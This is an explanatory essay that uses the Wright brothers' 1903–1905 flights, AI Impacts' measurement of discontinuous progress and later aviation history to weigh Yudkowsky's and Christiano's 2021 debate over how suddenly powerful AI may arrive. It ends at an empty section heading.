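# The Wright brothers' first flight and the argument over sudden AI progress

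## What flew in 1903, and what had flown before

On 17 December 1903 Orville and Wilbur Wright, two bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, flew a powered aeroplane four times near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) still argue about what the flights show. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks powered flight simply happened one day and that very powerful AI may arrive in the same way. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), draws the opposite lesson, because he thinks the first aeroplane was unimportant until years of industrial work had improved it. The two debated the case in 2021.

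Their quarrel is about *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which weaker AI transforms the economy before the strongest AI arrives. As a test, he predicts that world output will double within a four-year period that ends before the first single year in which output doubles. At 3% annual growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. Yudkowsky thinks a fast takeoff, or "foom", is more likely, and that AI may go from limited to overwhelming effects with little economic warning. Both men use *discontinuity* to mean a single advance that puts a measured quantity well ahead of its past trend. Whether the Wright flight was a discontinuity depends on the quantity measured (the research group AI Impacts has tried several), and therefore on exactly what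 flew.

### From a kite to an aeroplane

The brothers started with balance. In a September 1901 lecture, Wilbur divided the problem of flight into wings, engines, and balancing and steering (Wright and Wright, *The Early History of the Airplane*, a 2008 edition of their articles). He thought the first two were partly solved. A machine weighing 8,000 pounds had already lifted itself in the 1890s, but it failed because its operators could not balance or steer it.

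The Wrights controlled sideways tipping by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. They tested this in the summer of 1899 on a five-foot kite with four control cords, according to *Wilbur & Orville Wright*, a chronology that NASA reissued (Renstrom, 2003). A small movable surface in front of the wings tilted the nose up or down. They added the third control, for turning the nose left and right, after wing-twisting caused a problem. In 1901 they found that the steeper wing also met more resistance, slowed down and dropped, so the glider swung the wrong way. A fixed vertical fin made this worse. In October 1902 they replaced the fin with a movable rudder linked to the wing-twisting, which solved most of the problem.

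The Wrights' first gliders performed poorly. The 1900 glider flew freely for a total of about two minutes. The 1901 glider had nearly twice the wing area but produced only about a third of the lift calculated from published tables of air pressure. The brothers stopped trusting the tables, and that autumn they built a wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees. They used those measurements to design the 1902 glider, which performed as calculated. It made between 700 and 1,000 glides that season, the longest covering 622½ feet.

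A powered machine then needed an engine and propellers. No manufacturer would supply a suitable motor, so the brothers and their machinist, Charles Taylor, built a four-cylinder engine whose output settled at about 12 horsepower. They also could not find a usable theory of propellers, so they worked one out by treating a blade as a wing travelling in a spiral. Their first pair turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed.

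### The four flights

On 14 December 1903 Wilbur left a downhill track, stalled, and came down 105 feet down the slope after three and a half seconds. The brothers did not count this as a flight. To count, a machine carrying a man had to raise itself by its own power, go forward without losing speed, and land at a point as high as its start. Three days later, Orville met that standard from level ground by flying 120 feet in 12 seconds. Wilbur then flew about 175 feet, Orville a little over 200, and Wilbur, at noon, 852 feet in 59 seconds. A gust wrecked the machine soon afterwards.

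Those distances are over the ground, and the machine was flying into a strong wind. Its wings respond only to its speed through the air, which was several times higher than its speed over the ground. Orville later put the wind at over 35 feet per second and his ground speed at 10, which makes an airspeed of about 45 feet per second, or 31 miles an hour. His telegram home, reprinted in the NASA history chapter *The Achievement of Flight*, also gives 31 miles an hour. The brothers' press statement of January 1904, in Smithsonian Education's *First Flight*, gives 30 to 35 miles an hour through the air and 10 over the ground. By Orville's later figures, his 120 feet over the ground were equivalent to 540 feet in still air. The wind also explains why the Library of Congress (2017) credits Wilbur's last flight with a little more than half a mile, although it covered 852 feet of ground.

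### From 852 feet to 24 miles

Invention & Technology's *How The Airplane Learned To Fly* calls the 1903 machine possibly the worst aeroplane ever to fly, and credits practical flight to the work of the next two seasons at Huffman Prairie, a pasture near Dayton. In 1904 the brothers made 105 starts there and spent a total of 49 minutes in the air. From September they used a catapult to get up speed. Wilbur flew the first half-turn on 15 September and the first full circle five days later, and the year's best flight covered 2¾ miles.

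In turns, the machine would sometimes roll over whatever the pilot did, a fault that had not appeared in straight flight. The brothers did not fully overcome it until the end of September 1905. Within days their flights lengthened from minutes to more than half an hour. The Library of Congress' *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers* records that Wilbur flew 24⅕ miles in 39 minutes on 5 October. That was farther than all the flights of 1904 put together, and about 150 times the ground distance of the best flight at Kitty Hawk 22 months earlier. Airspeed had risen from roughly 31 miles an hour to 38.

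The Wrights then stopped flying until May 1908 because they feared that rivals would copy their design, according to The Henry Ford's *Wilbur Wright Flying near the Launching Derrick*. The US Army's ordnance board had turned them down twice in 1905, the first time because the machine had not reached "the stage of practical operation", and many people doubted that they had flown at all. *Scientific American* declared the doubts over only after the flights of May 1908, in a report quoted by the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Wilbur's public flights at Le Mans, France, convinced European sceptics that August, and on 31 December he stayed up for two hours and 20 minutes. Most of the world therefore accepted that the aeroplane worked only in 1908, when it could already turn, carry a passenger and fly for hours.

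### What had flown before

Other people had already done nearly everything the Flyer did, though never all of it in one machine.

| Date | Craft | Held up by | Engine | Person aboard | Approximate distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1884 | *La France*, French army airship | Gas | Electric | Yes | 5 miles, returning to its start |
| October 1890 | Clément Ader's *Éole* | Wings | Steam | Yes | 165 feet, inches above the ground |
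| 1891–96 | Otto Lilienthal's gliders | Wings | None | Yes | Up to 820 feet, downhill |
| May 1896 | Samuel Langley's model No. 5 | Wings | Steam | No | 3,300 feet |
| November 1896 | Langley's model No. 6 | Wings | Steam | No | 4,800 feet |
| October 1901 | Alberto Santos-Dumont's airship No. 6 | Gas | Petrol | Yes | 7 miles, round the Eiffel Tower |
| October 1902 | The Wrights' third glider | Wings | None | Yes | 622 feet, downhill |
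| December 1903 | The Wright Flyer | Wings | Petrol | Yes | 852 feet |

The Flyer ranks low by distance over the ground. Airships had gone many times farther, Langley's pilotless models had gone four to six times as far, and Lilienthal had nearly matched it without an engine. The Flyer comes first only if the list is restricted to machines that carried a person, on wings, under power, without losing height. That restriction is reasonable, since later aeroplanes share those features, but it is much of the reason 1903 looks sudden. Ader's hop comes closest to meeting it. His *Éole* left the ground under its own power, but he had no adequate means of steering it and did not sustain the flight.

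Langley is the most instructive of the predecessors. He was secretary of the Smithsonian Institution and probably the best-placed scientist in America. After his models flew, the War Department gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. His assistant Charles Manly developed an engine that produced about 52 horsepower and weighed roughly 200 pounds. On 7 October 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched the machine with Manly aboard, and it fell straight into the Potomac River. They tried again on 8 December, and it broke up as it left the track. Nine days later the Wrights flew with less than a quarter of the power. Langley had enlarged the general layout of his models without first learning to fly at full size, whereas the Wrights had made about a thousand glides before they fitted an engine. Lilienthal, by Wilbur's estimate, had spent only five hours in the air in five years.

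### Why level flight has a threshold

Wilbur had explained in 1901 why flight would come late and then all at once. A boat that makes 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still make four miles an hour with one. But if a flying machine needs 1,000 horsepower to do 50 miles an hour, and its wings cannot hold it up below 25, then by his figures it needs at least 500 horsepower to stay in the air. Shipbuilders could therefore begin with small achievements and improve on them, while in flying, Wright and Wright wrote, "the art must be highly developed" before any flight of useful length is possible.

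In modern terms, steady level flight has to satisfy two conditions at once:

- *L* = *W*: lift equals weight. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of airspeed, and a wing stalls if tilted too steeply, so this sets a minimum speed.
- *ηP* ≥ *DV*: engine power *P* times propeller efficiency *η* is at least drag *D* times airspeed *V*.

A craft that fails the second condition can still glide, losing height to overcome drag, but it cannot stay up. A slightly inferior aeroplane may therefore be unable to sustain flight at all, rather than flying slightly less well.

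By the Wrights' own figures, their machine had little power to spare. It weighed 605 pounds, or about 750 with a pilot. With a 12-horsepower engine, that is about 63 pounds per horsepower, which matches the figure in The Saturday Evening Post. At 66% efficiency, the engine delivered about eight useful horsepower, enough to overcome some 97 pounds of drag at 45 feet per second. The machine therefore had to produce nearly eight pounds of lift for each pound of drag.

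The Wrights had little power to spare. When their friend Octave Chanute, an engineer, visited the camp in November 1903, he told them that machinery usually lost about 20% of its power in transmission. They had allowed 5%, and the difference would have used up their entire surplus. They hung bags of sand from a drive chain to measure the friction, and got 5% again. A propeller as poor as Langley's would have lost them about a quarter of their useful power, which was more than the surplus. By the brothers' own arithmetic, the same aeroplane and engine with the older propellers would not have held level flight.

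Meanwhile, engines were improving gradually. Wilbur noted in 1901 that several builders had already made motors weighing nine pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' 1903 engine, designed to weigh no more than 200 pounds, came out nearer 17 pounds per horsepower, so it was no advance in engine-building. Their next engine gave 18 horsepower, the 1905 flights used about 20, and a new motor of 1906 gave more than 30 and was slightly lighter. The machine went abruptly from not staying up to staying up because better wings and propellers had reduced the power it needed to what a mediocre engine could supply.

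The power threshold explains less than it may seem to. The fourth flight, by Wilbur, lasted five times as long as Orville's first, on the same morning and with the same engine. It ended when Wilbur over-corrected with the front rudder. Once the machine had enough power, control limited its flights, and the brothers improved control through practice and repairs over the next two years.

### What informed people expected

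Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the best-known scientists in the United States, had argued in print that none of this was likely. His article of September 1901, *Is the Airship Coming?*, pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. He concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's toy able to lift an insect, and that carrying even one man would take "some new metal or some new force". The geometry is correct, and the Wrights had run into the problem as boys, when their bigger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse. But it applies only to machines of identical design, and it doesn't determine the size at which flight becomes impossible. That size depends on lift, drag and engine weight, which the Wrights measured.

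Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's first failure. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints his main objection, that speed alone holds the aeroplane up, so the pilot can never slow down to land. By then the brothers had landed about a thousand glides without an engine. Today in Science History quotes Newcomb's caveat that failure was not "a necessary conclusion" from experience. A harsher *New York Times* editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, called Langley's attempt a "ridiculous fiasco" and suggested that a working machine might take between one million and ten million years.

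Wilbur himself had been pessimistic. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he confessed to having told Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, a line quoted in Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*. He was recalling this seven years later, and it fits poorly with his lecture of September 1901, which calls a light enough engine "entirely practicable". Still, it matches the mood of that summer, when the glider would not lift and the tables had turned out to be wrong. By December 1903 the brothers were no longer guessing, because they had wind-tunnel results and a glider that had performed as those results predicted. Orville said in 1914 that they had expected to be first and had known the machine would fly just as it did. Newcomb did not change his mind. His book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* still included his case against long-distance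 flight when it came out in 1906, the year after Wilbur flew 24 miles.

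## How AI Impacts measures a jump, and what it found in aviation

Newcomb's bad forecast is weak evidence that flight arrived suddenly, because a forecaster may not know what engineers have already achieved. Between about 2015 and 2019, researchers at AI Impacts looked for firmer evidence. They collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, searched for historical data on them, and calculated how far each new record departed from the previous trend.

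### Years ahead of the trend

AI Impacts starts with a metric, one quantity to track over time. The same invention can be a jump on one metric and not on another. For example, a new cotton gin might raise the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day without much changing the cost of cleaning it.

The researchers then fit a trend to the earlier records. They assume a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly follow some other shape, and they take the average rate between the first and last points of the period they have chosen. For a straight line, the size of a jump is:

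*years ahead = (new record − last record) ÷ past gain per year − years since the last record*

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that had been gaining two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. The gain took five, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the trend. For an exponential trend, the same formula works on the logarithms of the records. Because the formula subtracts the years that have passed, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up the expected progress all at once scores zero.

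AI Impacts counts jumps of ten years or more, and calls those of 100 years or more "large". Because the formula produces a number even from very poor data, a researcher also judges whether the new record clearly departs from an established trend, and calls the jump "robust" if it does. When the earlier points are few or scattered, it is not very surprising if the next one misses a line drawn through them. AI Impacts does not normally score a record that has fewer than two earlier points.

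The choice of curve can greatly change the measured size of a jump. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the project, Katja Grace (2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of the trend on the usual assumptions. But the size of British warships, which she uses as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing faster than exponentially. On a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

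### Speed and height

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and finds only one jump of more than ten years, made by a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, in 1956 rather than by the Wrights. The Delta raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles an hour. Records had risen by just under 16 miles an hour a year since 1903, so the gain equaled nearly 20 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the roughly half a year since the previous record leaves a jump of 19 years. From 1956 to 1965 the record rose by an average of 129 miles an hour a year.

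We can learn little about 1903 from this, because the Wright flight is the first entry in the series and has no earlier record to beat. The entry also seems wrong. It is 6.82 miles an hour, Orville's ground speed on the first flight, whereas his airspeed was about 31. Correcting it lengthens the Delta's lead by less than a year.

Early aeroplanes do not appear in the altitude records either. A balloon had already reached 7,280 metres in 1803. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) finds six jumps since 1783: two by balloons, one by a German long-range gun in 1918, two by V-2 rockets, and one by pellets that a rocket and explosive charges sent into orbit around the sun in 1957. Early aeroplanes are also missing from the record for heights that people reached. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022), balloons held that record for most of the time before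 the Second World War. Propeller aircraft held it only from 1923 to 1927, and they took it without a jump. The record did rise faster around then, doubling from 11 kilometres in 1923 to 22 in 1935. The only robust jump was Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight of 1961, a jump of 23 years.

### The Atlantic crossing of 1919

Aeroplanes did produce one very large jump, in the speed of carrying people across the Atlantic. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots. Ships had held every earlier record, and AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of the trend in those records.

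The fastest liners went from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 26.06 knots in 1909, a gain of 0.221 knots a year. The flight beat the last ship record by 79.94 knots, which is 361 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the 9.7 years between that record and the flight leaves a jump of 351 years. The trend is a good one by the project's standards, because shipping lines competed for an unofficial title, the Blue Riband, and there are many records. An exponential trend through the same two ship records grows by about 1.3% a year and puts the flight only about 101 years ahead, which is still just enough to count as large.

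On Grace's account, not much happened in 1919 to make aeroplanes so much better. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, which was also the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. Grace points out in a note that even six years is generous, because it compares an aeroplane's momentary top speed with a ship's average over thousands of miles. On a fair comparison, the Flyer was probably not ahead at all.

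The Flyer could not cross the Atlantic, because a non-stop flight needed a range of about 1,600 miles and the best flight of 1903 covered 852 feet. Aeroplanes gained both speed and range over the next 15 years, but the extra speed could not affect the Atlantic speed record until one of them could fly all the way across. By then, their speed had grown by roughly six miles an hour a year since 1903, while the liners' had grown by about a quarter of a mile an hour a year. Aeroplanes were now about four times as fast as liners, so the first non-stop flight added all those years of gradual improvement to the record at once.

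Unlike the power threshold the Wrights had to cross, the 1,600-mile range threshold matters only because of the ocean's width, and nothing special happens to an aeroplane when it passes it. But the threshold did matter to anyone who wanted to cross quickly. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew had crossed by air in stages, which took more than ten days even though the longest stage took only about 15 hours.

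A jump in a record need not surprise people who follow the underlying technology. Someone plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes could presumably have seen this one coming. Grace makes the same argument about the first intercontinental missile, which in 1957 put the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic roughly 500 years ahead of the previous trend. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Once rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, an observer could have predicted that the record would leap when rockets gained enough range.

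The 1919 flight was not of much practical use either. Rick Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed at the end of it. He thinks the first version of a technology is almost always very poor, because its builders give up everything else to make it work at all, and that it then tends to improve quickly. The Wrights' aeroplane fits this pattern. Korzekwa bases the pattern on his own observations, not a statistical test, and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong.

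### Why a first flight has no score

None of these results includes a score for 17 December 1903, because the method cannot handle a *zero-to-one change*, the first time anyone does a thing at all. By the Wrights' standard, the distance a person had flown on wings, under power and without losing height, had been zero until then. The past gain per year was therefore also zero, and the formula divides by that gain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes such a case as "infinitely many years of progress in one step". The first scooter of a new brand is also a zero-to-one change, as is the first gain in any metric that starts at zero, so AI Impacts leaves such changes out of its count and treats them separately.

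This omission matters little if, as AI Impacts argues, firsts are seldom important when they happen. The first aeroplane was already 40 feet wide, for example, but nobody needed a wide flying machine. A first that does matter should also advance a broader metric that people were already measuring and improving, such as how far or how fast a person can travel. That metric has a past trend, so AI Impacts can score a jump in it.

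The Flyer does badly on this test. Airships had already gone much farther, balloons had gone far higher, and ocean liners were about as fast and could keep going for days. But the test measures only how well a new machine performs when it first appears. In 1903 the important fact about aeroplanes was how fast they were about to improve, which a comparison with past records can't show until the improvement happens.

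### Distance flown, 1890 to 1905

A slightly broader metric that counts gliders and brief hops avoids the division by zero, because piloted, winged craft then have records before 1903. The formula can score the Wrights against those records. AI Impacts has not done this calculation. The illustration below applies the group's formula to the distances in the previous section, using whole years and starting from Ader's hop of 165 feet in 1890 and Lilienthal's best glide of 820 feet, dated here to 1896.

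| Record | Distance | Against a linear trend | Against an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1903 | 852 feet | 7 years behind | 7 years behind |
| 1904 | 2¾ miles | 260 years ahead | 21 years ahead |
| October 1905 | 24⅕ miles | 110 years ahead | 6 years ahead |

The Wright brothers' 1903 flight is not a jump on this metric. It beat Lilienthal's distance by 32 feet after seven years, when the earlier trend would have predicted several hundred feet more. The jump came in 1904 at Huffman Prairie, when the Wrights already had an aeroplane that could stay up and were learning to turn it. The linear figure for that year compares a gain of 13,668 feet with a past rate of about 53 feet a year.

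AI Impacts would almost certainly not call the 1904 jump robust. The trend before it has only three points in 13 years, and the first is a hop that Ader did not sustain. Without Ader, the past rate depends entirely on the 32 feet between Lilienthal's best glide and Wilbur's best flight, and the linear jump grows from 260 years to about 3,000. Estimates that range from 21 years to 3,000 are too uncertain to measure the jump well. The early points also depend on things other than technology, since a glider goes farther from a higher hill. All these distances are measured over the ground. The fourth flight of 1903 covered more than half a mile through the air, but switching to air distance would lengthen the older records as well, because gliders also flew into the wind.

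The order of events is more reliable than the sizes of the jumps. Whichever of these trends is used, the 1903 flight is unremarkable and the 1904 flight is well ahead of the trend. The size of the 1905 jump depends more on the choice of curve, because by then the series was bending sharply upwards and an exponential trend had begun to account for it.

### How often trends jump

AI Impacts (2015), on a project page last updated in 2021, reports results for 38 metrics. Twelve of them (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced these jumps, including the 1919 flight, the missile, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, an Egyptian pyramid and the atomic bomb. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps.

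The researchers describe that 32% as a loose upper bound on how often technology in general behaves like this, because they picked trends that people thought might contain a jump. The ten events are also less varied than they sound, because four come from the speed of getting something across the Atlantic. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable, though she would be surprised if better work added or removed more than three events. She also says jumps were more common than she had expected.

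Jumps were much more common in metrics that describe a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 metrics of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the small and doubtful ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This might be because engineers can often improve one feature greatly if they accept worse results on others, as Alcock and Brown did when they gave up a bomber's load for range. Similarly, the atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per pound of explosive, but AI Impacts could not establish that it was a cheaper way to blow things up.

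Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of a faster trend, so a forecaster who has just seen one should expect more fast progress. Airspeed after 1956 and the Wrights' distances after 1904 both followed this pattern.

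### A survey that counts the Wrights

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid favoring jumpy trends. In *A prior for technological discontinuities* he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, which he expected to be close to random for this purpose. He read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity in their history, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which gives a base rate of 24%. If only a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large and robust jump, the rate falls to 8%.

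Aviation is one of the 12. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) gives as his reason that the Wrights were "more analytical and capable than any before them". This is a judgement about two people and does not depend on a metric. When a reader complained that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight, Sempere replied that the brothers had tried several designs, but their progress as a whole was fast and unusual enough to count. He was therefore scoring a burst of work over several years, while AI Impacts scores single records. His data file dates the jump to 1902, the year of the third glider, though that may be a slip for 1903.

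The reader had a better point than Sempere allowed in his reply. A few specialists may watch a number rise slowly for years, but everyone else has to respond to the technology when they find out about it. Most people found out about powered flight in 1908, and to them the change was sudden, even if the record at Huffman Prairie might look smooth on a graph.

A researcher from AI Impacts raised a different worry, that a field as broad as aviation contains many separate technologies and so has many chances for a jump in one of them. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow fields, and big jumps were equally common in both, at 24%. This is at best weak evidence against the worry, because the list has only 50 technologies and relies on one person's ratings.

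Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, responded to the survey when Sempere brought it up in a later discussion. He thought 24% was a reasonable figure for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he dismissed the aviation entry. He assumed it referred to the change from no flight to flight, which he considered "pretty irrelevant" to AI. He said the Flyer had little effect on anything people cared about and that few people had been working on flight.

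Shah's assumption does not quite match the survey, since Sempere recorded aviation's jump as coming after the technology's start. Shah's claim about the Flyer's effect is right for 1903, when the plane could not compete with an airship or a liner on anything travellers wanted. His claim about effort also seems roughly right. Langley and a few others were experimenting, but there was no aircraft industry whose engineers might already have found the easy improvements.

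## Yudkowsky and Christiano on whether the first flight was a discontinuity

Shah was repeating two points that Christiano had made against Yudkowsky in September 2021, that the Flyer had little impact when it first flew and that few people had been trying to build one. The two men were arguing in a private chat room on Discord. The exchange began on 14 September with Yudkowsky's running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay, and continued intermittently into October. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, also discussed the flight example, and other researchers, including Shah, joined the exchange.

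Both men usually argued from examples that suited them. Yudkowsky cited nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the evolution of human intelligence, while Christiano cited computers, ships and chess programs. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander calls this habit "reference class tennis". Flight is more useful than most of these cases because each man thought it supported him, so they had to argue about how to interpret it.

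### Yudkowsky: one day it flew

Christiano argued in his essay that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. Yudkowsky accepted, in a weak sense, that a slightly worse one would come first. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became critical, the same pile of material was almost critical, and nobody could do much with it. The Wrights had built earlier machines too, but "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower".

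Taken literally, this claim has to be right. A machine 80% slower than the Flyer would have had an airspeed of about six miles an hour. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so at that speed the Flyer's wings would have held up about 30 of its 750 pounds.

But an aeroplane can be worse in ways other than speed. The Wrights' 1902 glider had flown downhill with the same controls, and Langley's models had flown under power with nobody aboard. So Yudkowsky's blunter claim from later that September, "Previous stuff didn't fly", is wrong as it stands. Only the combination of a pilot, wings and sustained level flight had no weaker predecessor.

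Yudkowsky's more general claim holds up better. He argued that a design with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect, and asked where anyone could find a company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. With older propellers, the Flyer would have been nearly the same machine, but it could not have stayed up. Yudkowsky was also right that the Flyer didn't need an unprecedented material to be a break with the past. The Wrights built the Flyer from wood and cloth and gave it a mediocre engine. Alexander paraphrases the argument as saying that the Wrights did not take a failed aeroplane and give it four times the wingspan. They had tried a bigger wing in 1901, and it had disappointed them.

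Yudkowsky was arguing about effects on the world, but the Flyer had almost none. It could fly, yet for several years it made no difference to anyone's travel or to any army. The case therefore supports an abrupt change only in what a machine can do.

Yudkowsky also said that nobody in 1903 could have predicted much about the flight from the history of travel, even if a historian could later fit it neatly into a story. Flying magazine takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that so many people claimed to have flown around 1900 that the aeroplane was obviously an invention whose time had come. This was harder to see then, and Newcomb and the *New York Times* both missed it. Even a forecaster who sensed that the aeroplane was coming would not have known whether to expect it in 1903 or 1913.

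Yudkowsky allowed that a forecast could work when some quantity follows a steady graph, the forecaster knows what level matters, and that level is not far off. The Wrights were nearly in this position by the end of 1902, when they could calculate how much power they needed and engines were steadily improving. Their own experiments gave the two brothers about a year's notice, which fits Yudkowsky's complaint about broad historical trends but not the idea that the flight was unforeseeable.

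### Christiano: an innovation that had to become an industry

On 21 September Christiano asked for any example, other than nuclear weapons, of a technology with the kind of abrupt impact Yudkowsky expected from AI. Yudkowsky replied that one could as easily point to the Wright Flyer. Christiano disagreed, writing that somebody had to make the Flyer much better before it was important, and that it became more like an industry as that happened. He thought this was closely related to why so few people had been working on it.

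This reply rests on a contrast between innovation and industry. An innovation is a new thing that few people work on. It can improve abruptly because nobody has yet taken the easy steps, but it starts small. As it becomes more valuable, it attracts money and competitors, who use up the easy steps, and progress becomes steadier. If Christiano is right, a technology will seldom improve abruptly while it is important.

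Yudkowsky suspected that this reasoning could make anything look smooth. He asked whether Christiano would dismiss the atomic bomb too, since someone could surely draw a smooth graph of destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry. Christiano did not, and called the bomb a more extreme case than almost any other. But he noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and thought the bomb needed a few more years and tens of billions more to become a significantly cheaper way to destroy or deter. The bomb also came out of a very large industry, since by his estimate the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions.

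Later that week Cotra restated Christiano's position in a more testable form. She said he expects smooth progress in quantities that many people are trying hard to improve, such as cost per mile travelled, but not in quantities that almost nobody is trying to improve, such as height flown. Height is a poor example, because balloonists had been setting altitude records since 1783. Time aloft in a powered aeroplane would have been a better one. Her version predicts a long delay and a lot of investment between the first flight and any large effect on travel, with steady progress in the meantime on the things customers pay for.

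### From Kitty Hawk to the airlines

The delay was very long.

| Date | Event | Approximate years after December 1903 |
|---|---|---|
| July 1909 | Louis Blériot flies across the English Channel | 5½ |
| August 1909 | The US Army buys its first aeroplane | 5½ |
| January 1914 | First scheduled passenger service | 10 |
| 1914–18 | Warring countries build well over 100,000 aircraft | 11–15 |
| 1936 | The Douglas DC-3 airliner enters service | 32 |
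| 1956 | US airlines carry more intercity passengers than trains | 52 |
| 1958 | Airlines carry more passengers across the Atlantic than liners | 54 |

The Army started small, with an Aeronautical Division of three first lieutenants in 1907 (U.S. Department of War, 2019). That December Wilbur told the ordnance board that he could supply a machine for $25,000, and 18 days later the Signal Corps invited bids (U.S. Army Aviation Museum, *The 1909 Wright military flyer*). In the 1909 trials Orville averaged 42.583 miles an hour against a required 40, which earned a $5,000 bonus and brought the price to $30,000 (U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission). The Wright machine was the Army's only aeroplane for nearly two years (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Wright 1909 Military Flyer*).

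Speed improved gradually in this period, by roughly two miles an hour a year from the first Flyer to the Army's machine. Blériot's crossing, at a little over 20 miles, was shorter than Wilbur's 1905 flight around a pasture, but it impressed people far more because it was over the sea.

The first scheduled airline flew across Tampa Bay in Florida. On 1 January 1914 a former mayor of St. Petersburg paid $400 at auction to be its first passenger, on a 23-minute flight (University of South Florida's *Tony Jannus and the Benoist XIV*). The regular fare was $5 for 18 miles, and the trip took about 11½ hours less than the train, according to a National Air and Space Museum note quoted in Stuck at the Airport's *Jan 1 anniversary of the world's 1st scheduled airline* (2024). The line closed after three months. Amusing Planet's *St. Petersburg-Tampa Airboat Line* (2023) credits it with 1,205 passengers,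 172 regular trips and about 7,000 miles, and says it was subsidised. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 7,000 miles is fewer than 400 crossings, too few for 1,205 passengers if each flight carried only one, as the aeroplane on the opening flight did. Even 1,205 passengers, the highest count, would have brought in only about $6,000 at the regular fare.

By Cotra's measure, the aeroplane of 1914 was a poor product. Its passengers paid about 28 cents a mile, while American railways charged two or three. Flying saved much time, but only because the railway had to go round the bay.

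War did far more than passenger travel to turn aviation into an industry. The transport geographers Bowen and Rodrigue say the First World War was a powerful spur to commercial aviation and left behind surplus aircraft and thousands of unemployed pilots. Governments then paid for much of the industry's development. European states set up airlines, and the United States heavily subsidised airmail. WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation* says the effect of patents on the industry is hard to determine because government intervention was so important from the years before the First World War to the end of the Second.

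Growth in this period was fast by everyday standards. An army that owned one aeroplane in 1910 was fighting by 1918 alongside allies who had built tens of thousands. But the machines improved model by model. The Fokker Trimotor, the most popular airliner of the early interwar years, carried 8 to 12 passengers up to 1,100 kilometres, at up to 170 kilometres an hour. The DC-3 carried 28 passengers more than 2,400 kilometres, at 310 kilometres an hour. Historians often call it the first airliner that could make money from fares alone. American passenger numbers rose from 462,000 in 1934 to 1.9 million in 1939, or about a third each year.

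Flying was still for the rich in 1936, when Pan American charged $1,438 for a return trip between San Francisco and Manila, or about $26,900 in 2020 dollars according to Bowen and Rodrigue. Over some 16,000 miles, the 1936 fare works out to about nine cents a mile, a third of the Tampa fare before adjusting for inflation. Two fares on such different routes aren't enough to tell whether prices fell smoothly, but the fall clearly took decades.

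Jets are harder to reconcile with Cotra's version. According to Bowen and Rodrigue, the Boeing 707 and other early jets doubled the speed of air travel from 1958, and airliners other than Concorde have hardly become faster in the sixty years since. Speed increased in this one large step even though many well-funded engineers were trying to improve it. Christiano could fairly reply that the 707 was only the first successful jetliner, not the first, and that its builders drew on years of military work on jets. That would support the claim that investment comes first, but the speed of air travel still did not improve smoothly.

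### Did the Wrights know a secret?

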